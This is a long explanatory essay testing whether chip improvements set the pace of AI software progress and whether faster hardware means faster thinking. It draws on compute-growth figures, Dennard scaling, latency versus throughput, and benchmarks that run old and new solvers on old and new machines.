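# Whether hardware trends determine AI software progress, and whether faster hardware means faster thought

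## The two claims and the terms needed to test them

Computer chips have improved on an unusually regular schedule since the 1960s. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later the head of the chip maker Intel, noticed that the number of transistors (tiny switches) on a chip kept doubling, and manufacturers have since doubled it about every two years. Software for artificial intelligence (AI) has no such schedule, because its progress depends on when people discover better methods. Forecasters who want a date for some future level of machine ability have therefore often relied on hardware trends. They mainly make two inferences. The first is that AI software must improve along with chips, because chips improve steadily. The second is that minds running on faster chips will think faster and so get more done.

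Each claim combines several steps of reasoning, though both can sound like truisms. Words like "speed" and "computing power" tend to change meaning from step to step.

### Hardware as a timetable for software

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and writer on the future of technology, came close to making the first claim. In Scientific American's *Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), he predicted that a $1,000 computer would "at least match the processing power of the human brain" by about 2020, and expected people to have largely mastered the software for intelligence by 2029.

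In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) estimated when hardware would match the brain's calculation rate. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second for one brain. He then fitted a curve to twentieth-century calculators and computers to predict that $1,000 would buy that much computing around 2023, and one cent would around 2037. He argued that an error of several powers of ten in the brain estimate would move the dates by only a few years because the curve climbs so steeply.

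Kurzweil did not think that a machine would be intelligent just because it was big enough. The same essay describes hardware capacity as necessary but not sufficient, and in Edge's *The Singularity* he granted that the software was the controversial part of the forecast. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* finds that the dated prediction in his 2005 book does not mention software, while another passage ranks software as even more critical than hardware. He comes near the strong claim because his account gives software a timetable too. Researchers would copy the software of intelligence from the brain, using scanners that would improve exponentially, much as chips do.

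### Faster chips, faster thinkers

Eliezer Yudkowsky stated the second claim compactly in his 1996 essay "Staring into the Singularity": "Computing speed doubles every two subjective years of work" (quoted in Papworth 2005, *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*). The word "subjective" matters because the engineers could themselves be programs. Human engineers need two years to double the speed of computers, but programs moved to chips that run twice as fast would fit two years of thinking into one calendar year. Yudkowsky concluded that each doubling would take less calendar time than the one before. Kurzweil reasoned similarly about scientists whose nonbiological brains ran a thousand times faster than ours, writing that one year would be like a millennium for them.

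Yudkowsky soon qualified the passage after a challenge from the economist Robin Hanson. In *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, Yudkowsky (1998) described it as an illustration of positive feedback, not a technical argument. He conceded that nothing justified assuming that the doubling would continue forever or that AIs would have exactly human abilities. He also thought the passage was too cautious, because it counted gains in speed but not in intelligence.

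### What a better chip supplies

Moore's law is an observation about the number of transistors on a chip, though people also use the name loosely for trends in a chip's speed, its cost, and what programs can do with it. Sarah Constantin's *The Transistor Cliff*, a 2023 explainer in the magazine Asterisk, points out that Moore's original criterion included price. He counted transistors at the lowest cost per transistor, so the number on a chip can keep rising even after the cost per transistor stops falling. Electrons have less far to travel on a denser chip, so on Kurzweil's account each doubling of the transistor count also doubles the circuits' speed, which quadruples computing power. He then tracked calculations per second per unit of cost instead of transistors, which is roughly what *price-performance* means in AI forecasting.

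The usual unit of computing work is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a single multiplication. *Compute* is the amount of this work, in FLOP for a finished job and in FLOP per second for a machine. Price-performance is then the number of FLOP per second that one dollar of hardware buys. For the job of building an AI system, Asterisk gives a simple formula:

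compute = training time × number of processors × peak speed × utilization

Utilization is the share of time that processors spend calculating rather than waiting for data from memory or from one another. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 processors, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, perform 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP when they run at 40% utilization for 10 million seconds (about four months). A company could double that total without better chips, either by using 2,000 processors or by running the original 1,000 for eight months, so growth in compute doesn't necessarily mean that hardware improved.

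AI companies use compute both to train models and to run them. A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, consists mostly of a very large set of numbers called parameters. During *training*, a program works through a large body of text and repeatedly adjusts the parameters until the model predicts the text well. *Running* the model, or inference, uses the parameters to answer a question without changing them. The model produces its answer one token at a time, and each new token depends on the ones before it. A token is a unit of text, about three quarters of an English word. Most estimates of progress come from training, but a model's thinking speed depends on how fast it runs.

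### What better software adds

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), by Anson Ho, defines software progress as a fall in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. If a newer model reaches the same score as an older one with a third of the training compute, something other than hardware improved. Ho's examples include filtering training data and moving from the LSTM, an older neural network design, to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models.

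That second example does not fit the usual vocabulary. Much of the literature calls the whole effect "algorithmic progress", and Epoch AI's overview page, *AI software progress*, reports this usage but lists data quality among the causes. Ho calls the name "probably a bit of a misnomer", since cleaner data is not an algorithm. *Software progress* is a more accurate name for the whole fall in required compute, whatever in the software caused it, and *algorithmic progress* for the part that comes from better algorithms. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) groups several estimates under "algorithmic progress", though they measure different quantities. One tracks the training compute needed for a given performance, while another starts from prices and divides out the fall in the price of hardware.

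Hardware and software gains meet in one identity:

effective compute = software efficiency × compute

Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 10²⁴ FLOP, and two years later trains another with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, using software that needs only a third as much compute for the same result. Compute has grown by a factor of 4, efficiency by a factor of 3, and effective compute by a factor of 12, so the old software would have needed 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match the new model. Because the factors multiply, a forecaster must use logarithms to find each one's share of the growth. Log 4 is about 56% of log 12, so compute accounts for about 56% of the growth and software for about 44%.

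This bookkeeping assumes that the two factors are independent, and they could fail to be so in two ways.

The value of a software improvement may change with the scale at which it is used, in which case the improvement is *scale-dependent*. Ho draws capability as a line that rises with training compute, and a software improvement as a shift of that line to the left. The identity works neatly if the old and new lines are parallel, because the gain is then the same factor at every scale. Suppose instead that new software is worth a factor of 3 at 10²⁴ FLOP but a factor of 6 at 4 × 10²⁴. A laboratory that moves from the old software at the smaller scale to the new software at the larger one increases its effective compute 24 times. More compute with the old software would have brought a factor of 4, and new software at the old scale a factor of 3, which together make 12. The remaining factor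 of 2 cannot be attributed to either alone, so any percentage split between hardware and software has to assign it by convention. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) examines how algorithmic advances interact, and whether a few large ones or many small ones account for the total.

Even if the factors are independent in size, hardware could still have helped produce the software gains. Researchers find better software partly by testing ideas on computers, and the compute this uses is called *experimental compute*. If more of it yields more discoveries, then some of the factor of 3 in the example is a delayed effect of hardware. The identity would still give the right total, but it would no longer show how much of that total was due to hardware.

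### Latency and throughput

None of the quantities so far measures how quickly anything thinks. Measuring that requires distinguishing *latency*, the time that one step or one chain of dependent steps takes, from *throughput*, the amount of work finished per second across all the tasks running in parallel.

Suppose a machine serves 100 users at once and produces 50 tokens per second for each, so a 1,000-token answer takes 20 seconds. Adding a second, identical machine doubles throughput from 5,000 to 10,000 tokens per second and lets 200 users ask questions at once, but each user still waits 20 seconds. The second machine cannot start on the second half of an answer while the first machine writes the first half, because each token depends on the earlier ones. *Thinking speed*, meaning how quickly one system completes a chain of dependent reasoning steps in wall-clock time, is therefore a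 matter of latency, while the total FLOP per second across a building full of chips is a matter of throughput.

Kurzweil's estimate for the brain includes a total of 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, which is a throughput. He uses it to predict when brain-sized hardware will become affordable. His figure of 200 calculations per second for a single connection is closer to a latency, and he uses it when he describes electronic circuits as about ten million times faster than the brain's. A machine could match the total and still work through an argument more slowly than a person does, or far more quickly, depending on how many of its operations need the results of earlier ones.

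Processor speed and total computing power are easy to confuse in an argument. In *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated the views of Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist who expected machines to outstrip human intelligence. Hanson took Vinge to mean that rates of progress increase with processor speed. Hal Finney defended a version of the idea by comparing the world's total computer power with its total brainpower. His argument concerns quantity rather than speed, and evidence for one need not support the other.

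### Three meanings of "determine"

"Hardware determines software progress" can mean at least three things, and it helps to ask what each implies would happen if chips stopped improving.

In its strong form, the first claim is that hardware sets the **pace** of software progress. If hardware stopped improving, software would stop too, or nearly so, and a forecaster could predict software progress from the hardware trend and little else. In Kurzweil's version, chips and brain scanners are two products of one accelerating process, so the hardware trend could reliably predict software progress without causing it. An argument that hardware drives the search for software needs a mechanism, such as the roboticist Hans Moravec's proposal that more powerful machines let researchers find better programs.

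It can mean that hardware sets a **ceiling** on what software can do. Software could then keep improving after chips had stalled, up to the best that existing machines can support, or it could stay far below the ceiling for decades while chips improved. Vinge held roughly this view in his 1993 essay *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*. He thought it probably foolish to expect human-level AI before there was hardware as powerful as a brain, and he expected the software to take long enough that hardware would be well past that point by the time the software arrived. He allowed that weaker hardware might do if people would settle for a mind that was literally slow. In his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge described a more pessimistic possibility, as one way his forecast might fail. The maximum effectiveness of software might grow only with the logarithm of the hardware's effectiveness.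 Going from a thousand units of hardware to a million would then double the ceiling, and doubling it again would take a trillion.

Or it can mean only that hardware is **one input among several**, alongside researchers, data and ideas. If hardware fell short, software progress would slow by an amount that depends on how well the other inputs could replace it. Almost nobody disputes this reading, but showing that hardware is an input doesn't show that it sets the pace of progress. Finney argued that many factors influence progress and that powerful computers could still make a difference. Hanson agreed, but replied that without a fairly direct relationship between hardware and progress, nobody could tell whether the difference would be enough for the explosive growth under discussion.

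### The links in each chain

The first claim requires better chips to yield more compute. That compute might then raise capability directly, by running the same methods on a larger scale, or indirectly, by making new methods worthwhile or easier to discover. Either route could work without the other. The second claim depends much more on its first step, that faster chips reduce the time a chain of reasoning takes. If they don't, the claim doesn't support any conclusion about more capable minds or faster research, however much total compute the world has.

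| Claim | Link | Section that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Better chips, better software | Better chips account for the growth in compute | How much of AI's growth in computing power comes from better chips |
| | More compute raises capability while the program stays the same | Old programs on new machines and new programs on old machines |
| | Software efficiency improves in step with hardware | Estimating software progress in neural networks from released models |
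| | More compute raises the value of new algorithms | Algorithms that pay off only at large scale |
| | More compute leads researchers to new algorithms | How hardware helps researchers find better algorithms |
| Faster chips, faster thought | Faster chips shorten a chain of dependent reasoning steps | From chip speed to the speed of thought |
| | A mind that thinks faster can do more | Whether a faster mind is a more capable one |
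| | Faster thinking brings discoveries sooner | Whether faster thinking speeds up research |

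## How much of AI's growth in computing power comes from better chips

Until about 2004, when chip makers doubled the number of transistors on a chip, the transistors also got faster and the chip used no more electricity. Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM had explained why in 1974. If engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor to 0.7 of its old length and lower the voltage in proportion, the transistor takes up half the area, switches in 0.7 of the time and uses half the power. Twice as many transistors then fit into the same space, each switching about 1.4 times as fast, and the chip gives off no more heat. Engineers call this *Dennard scaling*. If designers used every transistor, one doubling multiplied a chip's computing power by about 2.8, rather than by Kurzweil's 4.

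The voltage could not keep falling because at very low voltages a transistor no longer shuts off completely, so current leaks through it even when it is idle. By the mid-2000s chip makers had mostly stopped lowering the voltage, and running smaller transistors at higher speeds would have overheated the chip. The clock rate, the number of basic steps a processor takes per second, stalled at around 3 to 4 billion (3 to 4 GHz). Asterisk dates the plateau to 2004.

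Transistor counts kept rising, and designers used the extra transistors to do more things at once. They put several processors, or cores, on one chip and adapted graphics processing units (GPUs), which contain thousands of simple arithmetic units, to work other than graphics. In Penn Engineering's *Is Moore's Law Really Dead?*, the computer engineer Ben Lee links the shift toward GPUs with scientific computing in the early 2000s, which needed gains in energy efficiency that Moore's law could not have provided. GPUs suit neural networks well because training consists mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers, and a GPU can work on many parts of a grid at once. Later chips added circuits that do only this kind of multiplication.

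Designers also built chips that calculate with shorter numbers. A circuit that multiplies 8-bit numbers needs far fewer transistors than one for 32-bit numbers, and neural networks still work with the extra rounding. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) describes a shift in AI training between 2019 and 2025 from 32-bit to 16-bit and partly to 8-bit arithmetic. All these changes raise throughput, but they reduce latency much less than faster clocks did.

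### How fast chips improve now

Doubling the number of transistors on a chip also used to make each transistor cheaper. According to Asterisk, the cost per transistor stopped falling in 2011 and has since risen. Computing as a whole kept getting cheaper, but apparently more slowly. Katja Grace (2017), of AI Impacts, found that the price of computing had fallen tenfold about every four years over the previous couple of decades, but was by then taking about twelve years to fall that much. She considered this finding tentative because her sources on price and performance kept contradicting one another.

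The best records on AI chips come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks the inputs to AI. To work out how long training runs should last, Epoch AI used an estimate that price-performance grows 1.35 times a year. In August 2026 Venkat Somala of Epoch AI published a newer figure of 1.49 times a year since 2023. He divided the combined performance of the chips sold in each quarter by what buyers paid for them, adjusted for inflation, so chips that sold more count for more. Price-performance grew 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips replaced the previous generation. A three-year series with one big change of generation can't establish that the long-run trend has sped up, and the uncertainty ranges for 1.35 and 1.49 overlap.

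Both figures describe theoretical peak speed. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), which charts Epoch AI's data, also uses theoretical peak speed, in this case for 32-bit arithmetic.

| What grows | Times per year | 90% range | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price-performance, earlier estimate | 1.35 | 1.25–1.47 | long-run trend | Epoch AI |
| Price-performance of chips sold | 1.49 | 1.36–1.66 | 2023–2025 | Epoch AI |
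| Speed per chip, AI chips in general (16-bit) | 1.38 | 1.28–1.48 | long-run trend | Pilz and colleagues |
| Speed per chip, leading AI supercomputers | 1.6 | 1.5–1.7 | 2019–2025 | Pilz and colleagues |
| Speed per watt, leading AI supercomputers | 1.34 | 1.25–1.43 | 2019–2025 | Pilz and colleagues |
| Memory bandwidth | about 1.19 | none given | two decades to 2023 | Asterisk |

Memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between memory and processor, has improved the slowest of these. Asterisk reported that it rose 30-fold in twenty years, while FLOP per second rose 90,000-fold. It calculated in 2023 that training compute could at most triple by 2030 if training runs could spend no more than twice as long moving data as they did then. Training compute has instead been tripling about every eight months. Chip designers got around the bandwidth limit largely by placing stacks of expensive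 high-bandwidth memory right beside the processor. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% of the component cost of AI chips in early 2024 to 63% by the end of 2025.

The computing power available to AI companies has grown much faster than any of the rates in the table. Epoch AI's *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) finds that the total capacity of the world's AI chips has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022, with a 90% range of 2.7 to 4.1.

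### Where the growth in training compute came from

The compute behind individual models has grown faster still. Epoch AI measures growth of 4.4 times a year across AI models since 2010, and its *Trends in AI* (2026) reports 5 times a year for the largest language models since 2020.

Epoch AI fitted separate trends to the speed of the chips, the number of chips and the length of the run, using the largest training runs since 2018. Each year, speed per chip grew by a factor of 1.41, the number of chips by 1.69 and the length of the run by 1.53, while total training compute grew by a factor of 4.17. The three rates multiply to only about 3.6 because many models lack a figure for at least one of the three. On a log scale, faster chips account for about 27% of the combined growth, additional chips for about 40% and longer runs for about 33%. Utilization may also have risen slightly, but only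 22 of the models have an estimate for it.

Pilz and colleagues compiled a dataset of 500 AI supercomputers and fitted trends to the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they began operating. The speed of these machines grew 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and early 2025 (90% range 2.4 to 2.7). The number of chips and the speed per chip each grew 1.6-fold a year, contributing equally to the growth. The dataset covers only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, so an unreported machine could shift the result somewhat.

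The growth splits evenly between more chips and faster chips, but hardware progress accounts for less than half of it because the faster chips also cost more. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's GB300 has about 200 times the performance of its P100 from 2016, at 5.5 times the price after inflation. A dollar therefore buys about 37 times as much performance, and the rest of the gain comes from spending more per chip. Pilz and colleagues found that the hardware cost of the leading supercomputers grew by a factor of 1.9 a year. Higher spending therefore explains about 70% of the growth in their performance, and better value per dollar about 30%.

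Two machines show how much of the growth in record-breaking computers comes from larger purchases. Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, led the field in 2019 with about 28,000 chips and cost about $200 million. Colossus, from Elon Musk's company xAI, led in March 2025 with 200,000 chips and an estimated cost of $7 billion. Colossus was 57 times as fast because it had 7 times as many chips, each 8 times as fast, but it cost 35 times as much. A dollar therefore bought only 1.6 times as much speed after six years. That gain is too low to be typical, since public laboratories often get discounts and the cost estimates can be off by a factor of three.

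When price-performance grows 1.3 times a year, a dollar buys about 14 times as much computing after a decade. Training compute that grows 4.5 times a year, in the middle of the usual range, rises 3.4 million times over the same period. On a logarithmic scale, cheaper computing accounts for roughly a sixth of that growth, or 1.1 of the 6.5 powers of ten. The remaining factor of about 250,000 came from buying more chips and running them for longer.

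Newer figures raise the share only slightly. With price-performance growing 1.49 times a year and training compute 5 times a year, cheaper chips explain a quarter of the growth. Training costs give a similar result. Epoch AI reports that they have grown 3.5 times a year while compute grew fivefold, which leaves 22% of the growth to factors other than spending. An older estimate by Ben Cottier and colleagues, which Pilz and colleagues cite, gives spending the smallest role. It has total training costs growing only 2.4 times a year, which, with compute growing 4.2 times a year, would leave almost 40% to other factors. That would require price-performance to grow about 1.75 times a year, faster than in any of the chip series, so part of the gap probably reflects better use of the chips or a mismatch between the datasets.

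### What the sum leaves out

One gain that Epoch AI's estimate leaves out comes from using shorter numbers. Epoch multiplies each chip's operations per second by the number of bits per operation, so a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long counts as no better. But a company that moves its training from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic can get close to twice the FLOP from the same chip. This gain comes partly from hardware, which must support the shorter format, and partly from software that keeps training stable despite the rounding. Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* likewise treats new number formats and specialized circuits as improvements on top of the 36% annual growth in 16-bit speed.

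Peak speed also doesn't capture improvements in moving data. According to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, capacity grew 2.6 times over one year when counted in 8-bit operations, but 4.6 times when measured by how well the chips run AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks). Running agents also depends on memory and on the connections between chips. The comparison covers running models rather than training them, but it suggests that FLOP per dollar can understate how much the hardware has improved for a given job.

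Price-performance is also biased, because a price includes the seller's profit. Nvidia earns high margins on its chips. Google pays roughly production cost for the chips it designs for itself, and its TPU v6e delivers over twice the performance per dollar of Nvidia's GB300. If strong demand kept Nvidia's prices high, some engineering progress became profit for Nvidia and appears in the sum as additional spending.

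Better chips also use less energy per computation, which made it possible to run so many of them at one site. At Summit's efficiency, Colossus would have needed about 740 megawatts instead of 300. Measures of computing power per dollar don't capture this benefit.

The sum also covers only growth since about 2010, not the starting level. At the older pace that Grace describes, a tenfold fall in price every four years, computing became 100,000 times cheaper over two decades, and AI researchers in 2010 had the full benefit of that. Their experiments were also tiny. Epoch AI lists a vision model from that year that took 3.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP to train, which a single chip in Colossus could perform in under a second at peak speed. Budgets could multiply so many times because they started close to zero, and growth from such a low base can't be repeated.

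### Whether spending rose because chips had become good enough

Someone who thinks hardware drives AI could accept all of this arithmetic and still argue that companies spent more because chips had become worth buying. On this view, nobody would have spent billions on 2010 chips, and better hardware made possible the growth that the arithmetic attributes to spending.

An investment boom on the present scale could not have happened without decades of falling computing prices. Customers bought about $32 billion worth of GB300s in the last quarter of 2025. At the P100's price per unit of performance, the same computing power would have cost almost $1.2 trillion, which no one would have paid for three months' supply.

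However, chip spending grew faster when price-performance was improving more slowly, the reverse of what we would expect if spending simply followed value for money. Total chip purchases in Epoch AI's data rose sevenfold while price-performance was nearly flat, from $3.8 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to $26.9 billion in the second quarter of 2024. Over the next six quarters, price-performance roughly doubled each year, but spending rose only 2.2 times, to $60 billion. Shortages held back some purchases in that later period, and the early sales data are thinner, so the real contrast may be a little smaller.

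In early 2023, Nvidia's H100 offered only about 27% more performance per dollar than its predecessor, the A100. The H100 went on sale in late 2022, just before the surge of 2023, so perhaps it was the first chip good enough to make the surge possible, but demand had changed more than the chips had. Epoch AI describes the surge as following the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, with the H100 as the chip that met the demand. People had seen what those models could do, and the models were the product of data and algorithms as well as chips.

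The difference between public and private buyers also suggests that better chips explain only part of the growth. Governments and universities could buy much the same chips as companies, but Pilz and colleagues found that the speed of the leading public machines grew 1.9 times a year, while that of the leading company machines grew 2.7 times. Companies expected to sell what they trained. Pilz and colleagues describe a cycle in which investment paid for better infrastructure, which produced more capable systems, which attracted users and further investment. That cycle requires hardware, but a forecaster could not have predicted from ch

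price-performance alone when it would speed up. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of newly sold chips grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024.

### Limits on further growth

If most of the growth came from buying more chips and running them for longer, it can continue only while companies can do both. Longer runs will probably stop contributing first. A company that trains for too long gets a model built on outdated chips and methods, and Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile. On current trends, the largest runs will reach that length around 2027, with a range of 2025 to 2029. Without longer runs, computing power would have grown about 2.7 times a year since 2018 instead of 4.17, so once runs stop getting longer, developers would have to add chips faster to keep up the pace.

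Pilz and colleagues expected electricity to become the main constraint. If the trends they found continue, the leading supercomputer of 2030 will need two million chips, $200 billion of hardware and 9 gigawatts of power, about as much as nine nuclear reactors generate. They thought companies would respond by spreading training runs over several sites. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also treats training runs on the scale of 10 gigawatts as feasible and does not expect energy to stop the growth of compute before the end of the decade. Single sites have also kept growing so far. Pilz and colleagues projected that the largest machine would reach the equivalent of one million H100s in June 2027, but in November 2026 Epoch AI already put Colossus 2, in Memphis, at the equivalent of 1.5 million.

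Memory chips are already in short supply. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that the scarce component in late 2024 and early 2025 was advanced packaging, the process that joins processor and memory into one unit. As packaging capacity expanded, high-bandwidth memory ran short, and four American chip designers used nearly all of the world's supply in the second half of 2025. All three big producers have effectively sold out, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines. CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem* reports that American carmakers, medical device manufacturers and retailers appealed to the government about the shortage in June 2026. The most advanced processor wafers may be the next bottleneck. AI chips used only about 11% of the capacity for these wafers in 2024 and 2025,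 so their designers could outbid phone and computer makers for more, but that gets harder as their share rises.

According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course in June 2026 to exceed their operating cash flow within months, after which they would need to borrow or find outside investors. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20 to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, so together they could increase their compute three to five times by taking a larger share of what exists. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) argues that scaling beyond that would require an economic transformation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) also names power, capital and the growth of the wider economy as possible limits,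 though in its model AI can loosen them by raising economic output, which pays for more compute.

If spending levels off, better chips will again become the main source of growth, but growth will be much slower. Training compute now grows fivefold in a year. With a fixed budget and price-performance growing 1.35 to 1.49 times a year, the same increase would take 4 to 5.5 years.

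## Old programs on new machines and new programs on old machines

Better chips help only if programs produce better results on them, and some computer scientists have doubted that programs do. Niklaus Wirth, who designed the programming language Pascal, complained in "A Plea for Lean Software" (1995) that software was slowing down more rapidly than hardware was speeding up. He credited the remark to a colleague, Martin Reiser, though people now call it Wirth's law. Wirth wrote that a text editor fitted into 8,000 bytes of memory around 1970. The editors of 1995 took a hundred times as much and ran no faster.

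Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, used a similar complaint against forecasts like Kurzweil's in his essay "One Half of a Manifesto" (2000). He argued that chips improve exponentially, but large programs stay brittle and grow to use all the available memory and processor time. He doubted that better chips would bring intelligent machines while software stayed that way.

Bloat doesn't show whether software has improved, because bloated programs also do more than their predecessors, and their makers often had good reason to save their own time instead of the computer's. A fair test keeps the task fixed and runs each generation of program on each generation of machine. Running the old program on the new machine measures the gain from hardware, and running the new program on the old machine measures the gain from software.

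### The 82-year calculation

The best-known example comes from linear programming, the mathematics of choosing quantities, such as how much of each product a factory should make, to minimize costs within set limits. *Designing a Digital Future*, a 2010 report by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), credits the example to the mathematician Martin Grötschel. A production planning model that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about one minute in 2003, a speedup of about 43 million times. Grötschel attributed a factor of roughly 1,000 to faster processors and roughly 43,000 to better algorithms.

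The 1988 program would have taken 43,000 minutes, or about a month, on a 2003 computer. The 2003 program would have taken 1,000 minutes, or about 17 hours, on a 1988 computer. On a log scale, algorithms account for 61% of the gain.

That example is a single model, and both the model and its field, linear programming, saw unusually large gains from algorithms. Robert Bixby, who helped create the commercial solvers CPLEX and Gurobi, measured many linear programs over almost the same years. His *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (2012) reports average gains of 3,300 times from algorithms and 1,600 times from machines between 1988 and 2004. Grötschel's model gained about 13 times as much from algorithms as the average one did. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) write that linear programming had the most measured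 algorithmic progress for its period of any related field they knew of. They add that the head of a solver company designed the benchmark and did the analysis, and so had an incentive to find large gains.

The dates of PCAST's example also matter, because it starts near the beginning of a burst of progress and stops near the end. In the mid-1980s most specialists thought the standard method, the simplex algorithm, had little room left to improve. Then a rival method that Narendra Karmarkar published in 1984 revived the field, and faster versions of both methods appeared around 1990. According to Bixby, the standard algorithms have hardly improved since 2004.

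### Optimization since 1990

Mixed-integer programming also requires some quantities to be whole numbers, such as the number of factories a company opens. Solvers work through a branching tree of linear programs, and much of their progress has come from ruling out branches early.

In late 2007 Bixby ran 1,892 real models on identical computers with twelve versions of CPLEX, the oldest from 1991, and stopped each run after 30,000 seconds. He multiplied the average speed-ups between successive versions and got a total speed-up of over 29,000 times, all of it from software. Gurobi added another factor of 16 between 2009 and 2012, and *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) cites a total of 780,000 for 1991 to 2015.

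These enormous numbers depend heavily on how they are measured. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) cites a test by Andrea Lodi that compared Bixby's oldest and newest versions directly and found a speed-up of only 68 times. The product of Bixby's step-by-step speed-ups would have equalled the direct ratio if he had used the same models at every step. But he left out the models that neither version in a pair could finish, so the set changed from step to step, and later steps counted hard models that the early versions had never solved. Lodi's figure, on the other hand, is probably too low. The 1991 version solved only 15% of his models within the time limit, and if a failed run counts as 30,000 seconds, a model that would have taken a year is recorded as taking about eight hours.

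Koch and colleagues avoided this problem by computing speed-ups only for models that both the old and new solvers could solve within a day. For each model, they compared the fastest of several solvers from around 2001 with the fastest of several from around 2020, both running on the same modern computer. The newer solvers were about 9 times as fast on linear programs and about 50 times as fast on mixed-integer programs.

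To measure the effect of faster hardware, Koch and colleagues ran a solver from 2000 on an 870 MHz Pentium III and on a modern Intel desktop processor. It ran 21 times as fast on the newer machine on average, with speedups from 16 to 47 times depending on the model it was solving. Twenty years of Moore's law multiply the number of transistors about a thousandfold, so most of the extra transistors didn't make this program faster. An old program can't use additional cores or new kinds of instruction unless someone rewrites or at least recompiles it. Koch and colleagues knew of no leading solver that used GPUs in 2020, because solvers work with grids of numbers that are almost all zeros and GPUs are built for grids with few zeros. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) reports that solvers have since begun to use GPUs effectively for linear programs.

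Bixby's factor of 1,600 equals 59% a year up to 2004, while a factor of 20 over the next two decades equals about 16% a year. The tests differ, but the drop is what one would expect from the end of Dennard scaling.

Faster machines do even less to expand the range of problems a program can solve. On the modern computer, the old solvers failed to solve 149 of the 240 models in a standard collection within a day. The new solvers solved those 149 in an average of 104 seconds. Raising the old solvers' time limit from two hours to a day, which is much like running them on a machine twelve times as fast, let them solve only 14 more models.

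Koch and colleagues left the failures out of their speed-up because including them would have made the result almost arbitrary. The factor would have been 37 with a one-hour limit, 335 with a 24-hour limit, and 8,125 with a heavy penalty for each failure. They also warn that developers had tuned the newer solvers on these collections, which makes those solvers look better than they are.

### Logic problems on a 1999 computer

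Few researchers have run modern programs on old computers. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) did so for the satisfiability problem, or SAT, in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*. A SAT solver looks for a way to set many variables to true or false that makes a long logical formula true. Engineers use such solvers to check chip designs, among other things.

Each program had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. The old computer was a 467 MHz Pentium III from 1999, and the new one was a machine with Intel Xeon processors from 2019. The table gives the average number of problems solved per program, based on three programs from each generation.

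| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Programs from 1996–2003 | 53 | 80 |
| Programs from 2016–2019 | 94 | 191 |

New programs on the old computer did slightly better than old programs on the new one. But the two combinations tie at 124 problems if a problem counts as solved when at least one of the three programs solved it. Fichte and colleagues conclude that algorithms have mattered at least as much as hardware in this field.

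The gains from newer hardware and newer programs depend heavily on each other. The new computer let the old programs solve 27 more problems and the new programs 97 more. Part of this difference may come from the choice of problems, since the number solved doesn't measure speed. But the gain varied just as much between individual programs. Grasp, from 1996, solved 73 problems on the old computer and 76 on one twenty years newer. MapleSat19, which won the 2019 competition, solved 195 on the new computer but only 77 on the old one, fewer than either of the other modern programs. Fichte and colleagues had no good explanation, but suspected that its developers had tuned it closely to modern hardware.

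Several choices in the comparison affect the balance between hardware and software. It excluded programs that use many cores in parallel, which understates what new hardware can do. It also limited memory to 512 megabytes and used problems that the old programs had some chance of solving, which hides cases where only modern software on a modern machine succeeds. Both generations of program ran under modern operating systems, because the old operating systems no longer work on current machines.

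### Chess programs moved in both directions

Deep Blue, the IBM supercomputer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had 30 ordinary processors and 480 chips built only for chess. Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, asked how slow a computer could be and still play at Kasparov's level with modern software. He reduced the number of positions that a strong program, Stockfish 8, could examine, and had it play 10,000 matches against slower versions of itself and against older programs. He then worked out which historical machines could have examined that many positions.

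Kasparov's level was about 2,850 on the Elo scale for chess, where a player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect about three points out of four. Stockfish needed 68 million instructions per second to reach that level, and a 100 MHz desktop processor from 1994 delivered about 70 million. With the right program, an ordinary desktop computer could have played at the champion's level three years before a supercomputer did. This result comes from a simulation, however, in which Hippke left the memory at its modern size, which he admits may be unrealistic for very old machines.

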